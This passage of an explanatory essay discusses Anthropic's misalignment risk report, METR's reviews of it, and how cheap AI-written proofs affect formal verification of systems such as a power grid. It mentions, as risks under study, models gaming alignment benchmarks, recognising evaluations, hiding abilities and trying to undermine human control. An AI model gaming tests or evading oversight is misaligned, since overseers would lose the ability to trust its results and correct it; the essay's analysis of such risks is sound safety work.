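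Nothing in the table is a proof. Anthropic supports the claims with experiments and judgement, and states many of its conclusions with words like "unlikely". Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 percent chance of severe hidden misalignment and a 60 percent chance that safeguards would contain it. That leaves a 0.8 percent chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain. Not all such cases would end in catastrophe, but claims of this strength can't support a figure like one in a million. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as its models having stronger hidden abilities or recognising evaluations more often than it believes.

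Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. An assurance that depends on limited capabilities weakens as models improve. The reviewers also described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

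Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly light review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a second review of Anthropic's report, had much more access than the first and covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Like the first review, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Grid operators and auditors can also disagree about where a limit should be, but they can usually measure whether a line has exceeded it.

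Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. In its assessment of the pace of research, METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Cotra argues more generally that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over months. Models might score well on companies' alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to game the tests.

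A model-based guarantee could improve on this without being perfect. If a developer published the world model, the specification and the proof, anyone could check the proof and criticise the assumptions. Critics doubt that publication would be enough, because a customer using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the chatbot is the system the proof covers. Confirming that would require ongoing inspection of the developer's hardware and software. A developer might also want to keep parts of the world model secret for the same commercial reasons that led to Anthropic's redactions.

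The comparison is still hypothetical for general-purpose AI, because nobody has a world model that could support a guarantee against the risks in Anthropic's report. For now, developers have to choose among forms of testing, monitoring and judgement.

### What do cheap proofs change?

AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. This should sharply reduce the cost of formal verification, which used to need a lot of expert labour. In 2024, critics of the approach already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but they expected it to help little with modelling and specification, which they considered harder.

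Suppose that 70 percent of the effort of producing a guarantee goes into the proof, 20 percent into the world model and 10 percent into the specification. If proofs took a hundredth of the effort, the total would fall by 69 percent. The proof would then account for about 2 percent of the remaining effort, so reducing it further would save almost nothing.

Software probably has the most to gain, because much of what surrounds a program is other programs that engineers can read. Some defenders of formal verification would concentrate on proving that the software in important infrastructure can resist attacks by AI. They don't expect to prove that the AI itself is safe. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't see this as a substitute for work on AI safety. Even perfectly secure infrastructure would not stop an AI system from causing harm through people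 or equipment outside it.

Proofs that take little effort to produce can also make up for some weaknesses in a world model. Engineers can allow for a wider range of conditions, such as any data centre disconnecting at any moment, even though this makes the proof much longer. They can repeat the proof whenever the system changes, which helps with rapid AI development. They can also remove assumptions one at a time to find out which ones matter. The three-line grid can carry 150 MW as long as every line can take 75 MW, so at that level it doesn't matter whether a line's true rating is 80 or 100 MW. At 180 MW, the proof holds only if every line can take 90 MW, so inspectors know to measure whether each one can.

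AI can help write world models and specifications too, but a proof checker can't confirm that they are right. In an extreme case, a model might include the assumptions that a line can carry at least 90 MW and that the same line can carry no more than 80 MW. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker would accept a proof that the grid never fails. Engineers can catch this by looking for an example of a grid that satisfies every assumption. They can also test whether the specification and model would have flagged past blackouts. An omission that hasn't yet caused a blackout would pass both tests. If the same AI system writes the controller, the model and the specification, one misunderstanding could affect all three.

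Making proofs easier to produce also makes it easier to search for plans that pass. Suppose again that the world model wrongly approves one plan in a million. If human planners submit ten plans a day, it will approve a dangerous one about once in 270 years, but if an AI system submits a million a day, it will approve one every day on average. To keep the old rate, the world model would have to become 100,000 times less likely to approve a dangerous plan.
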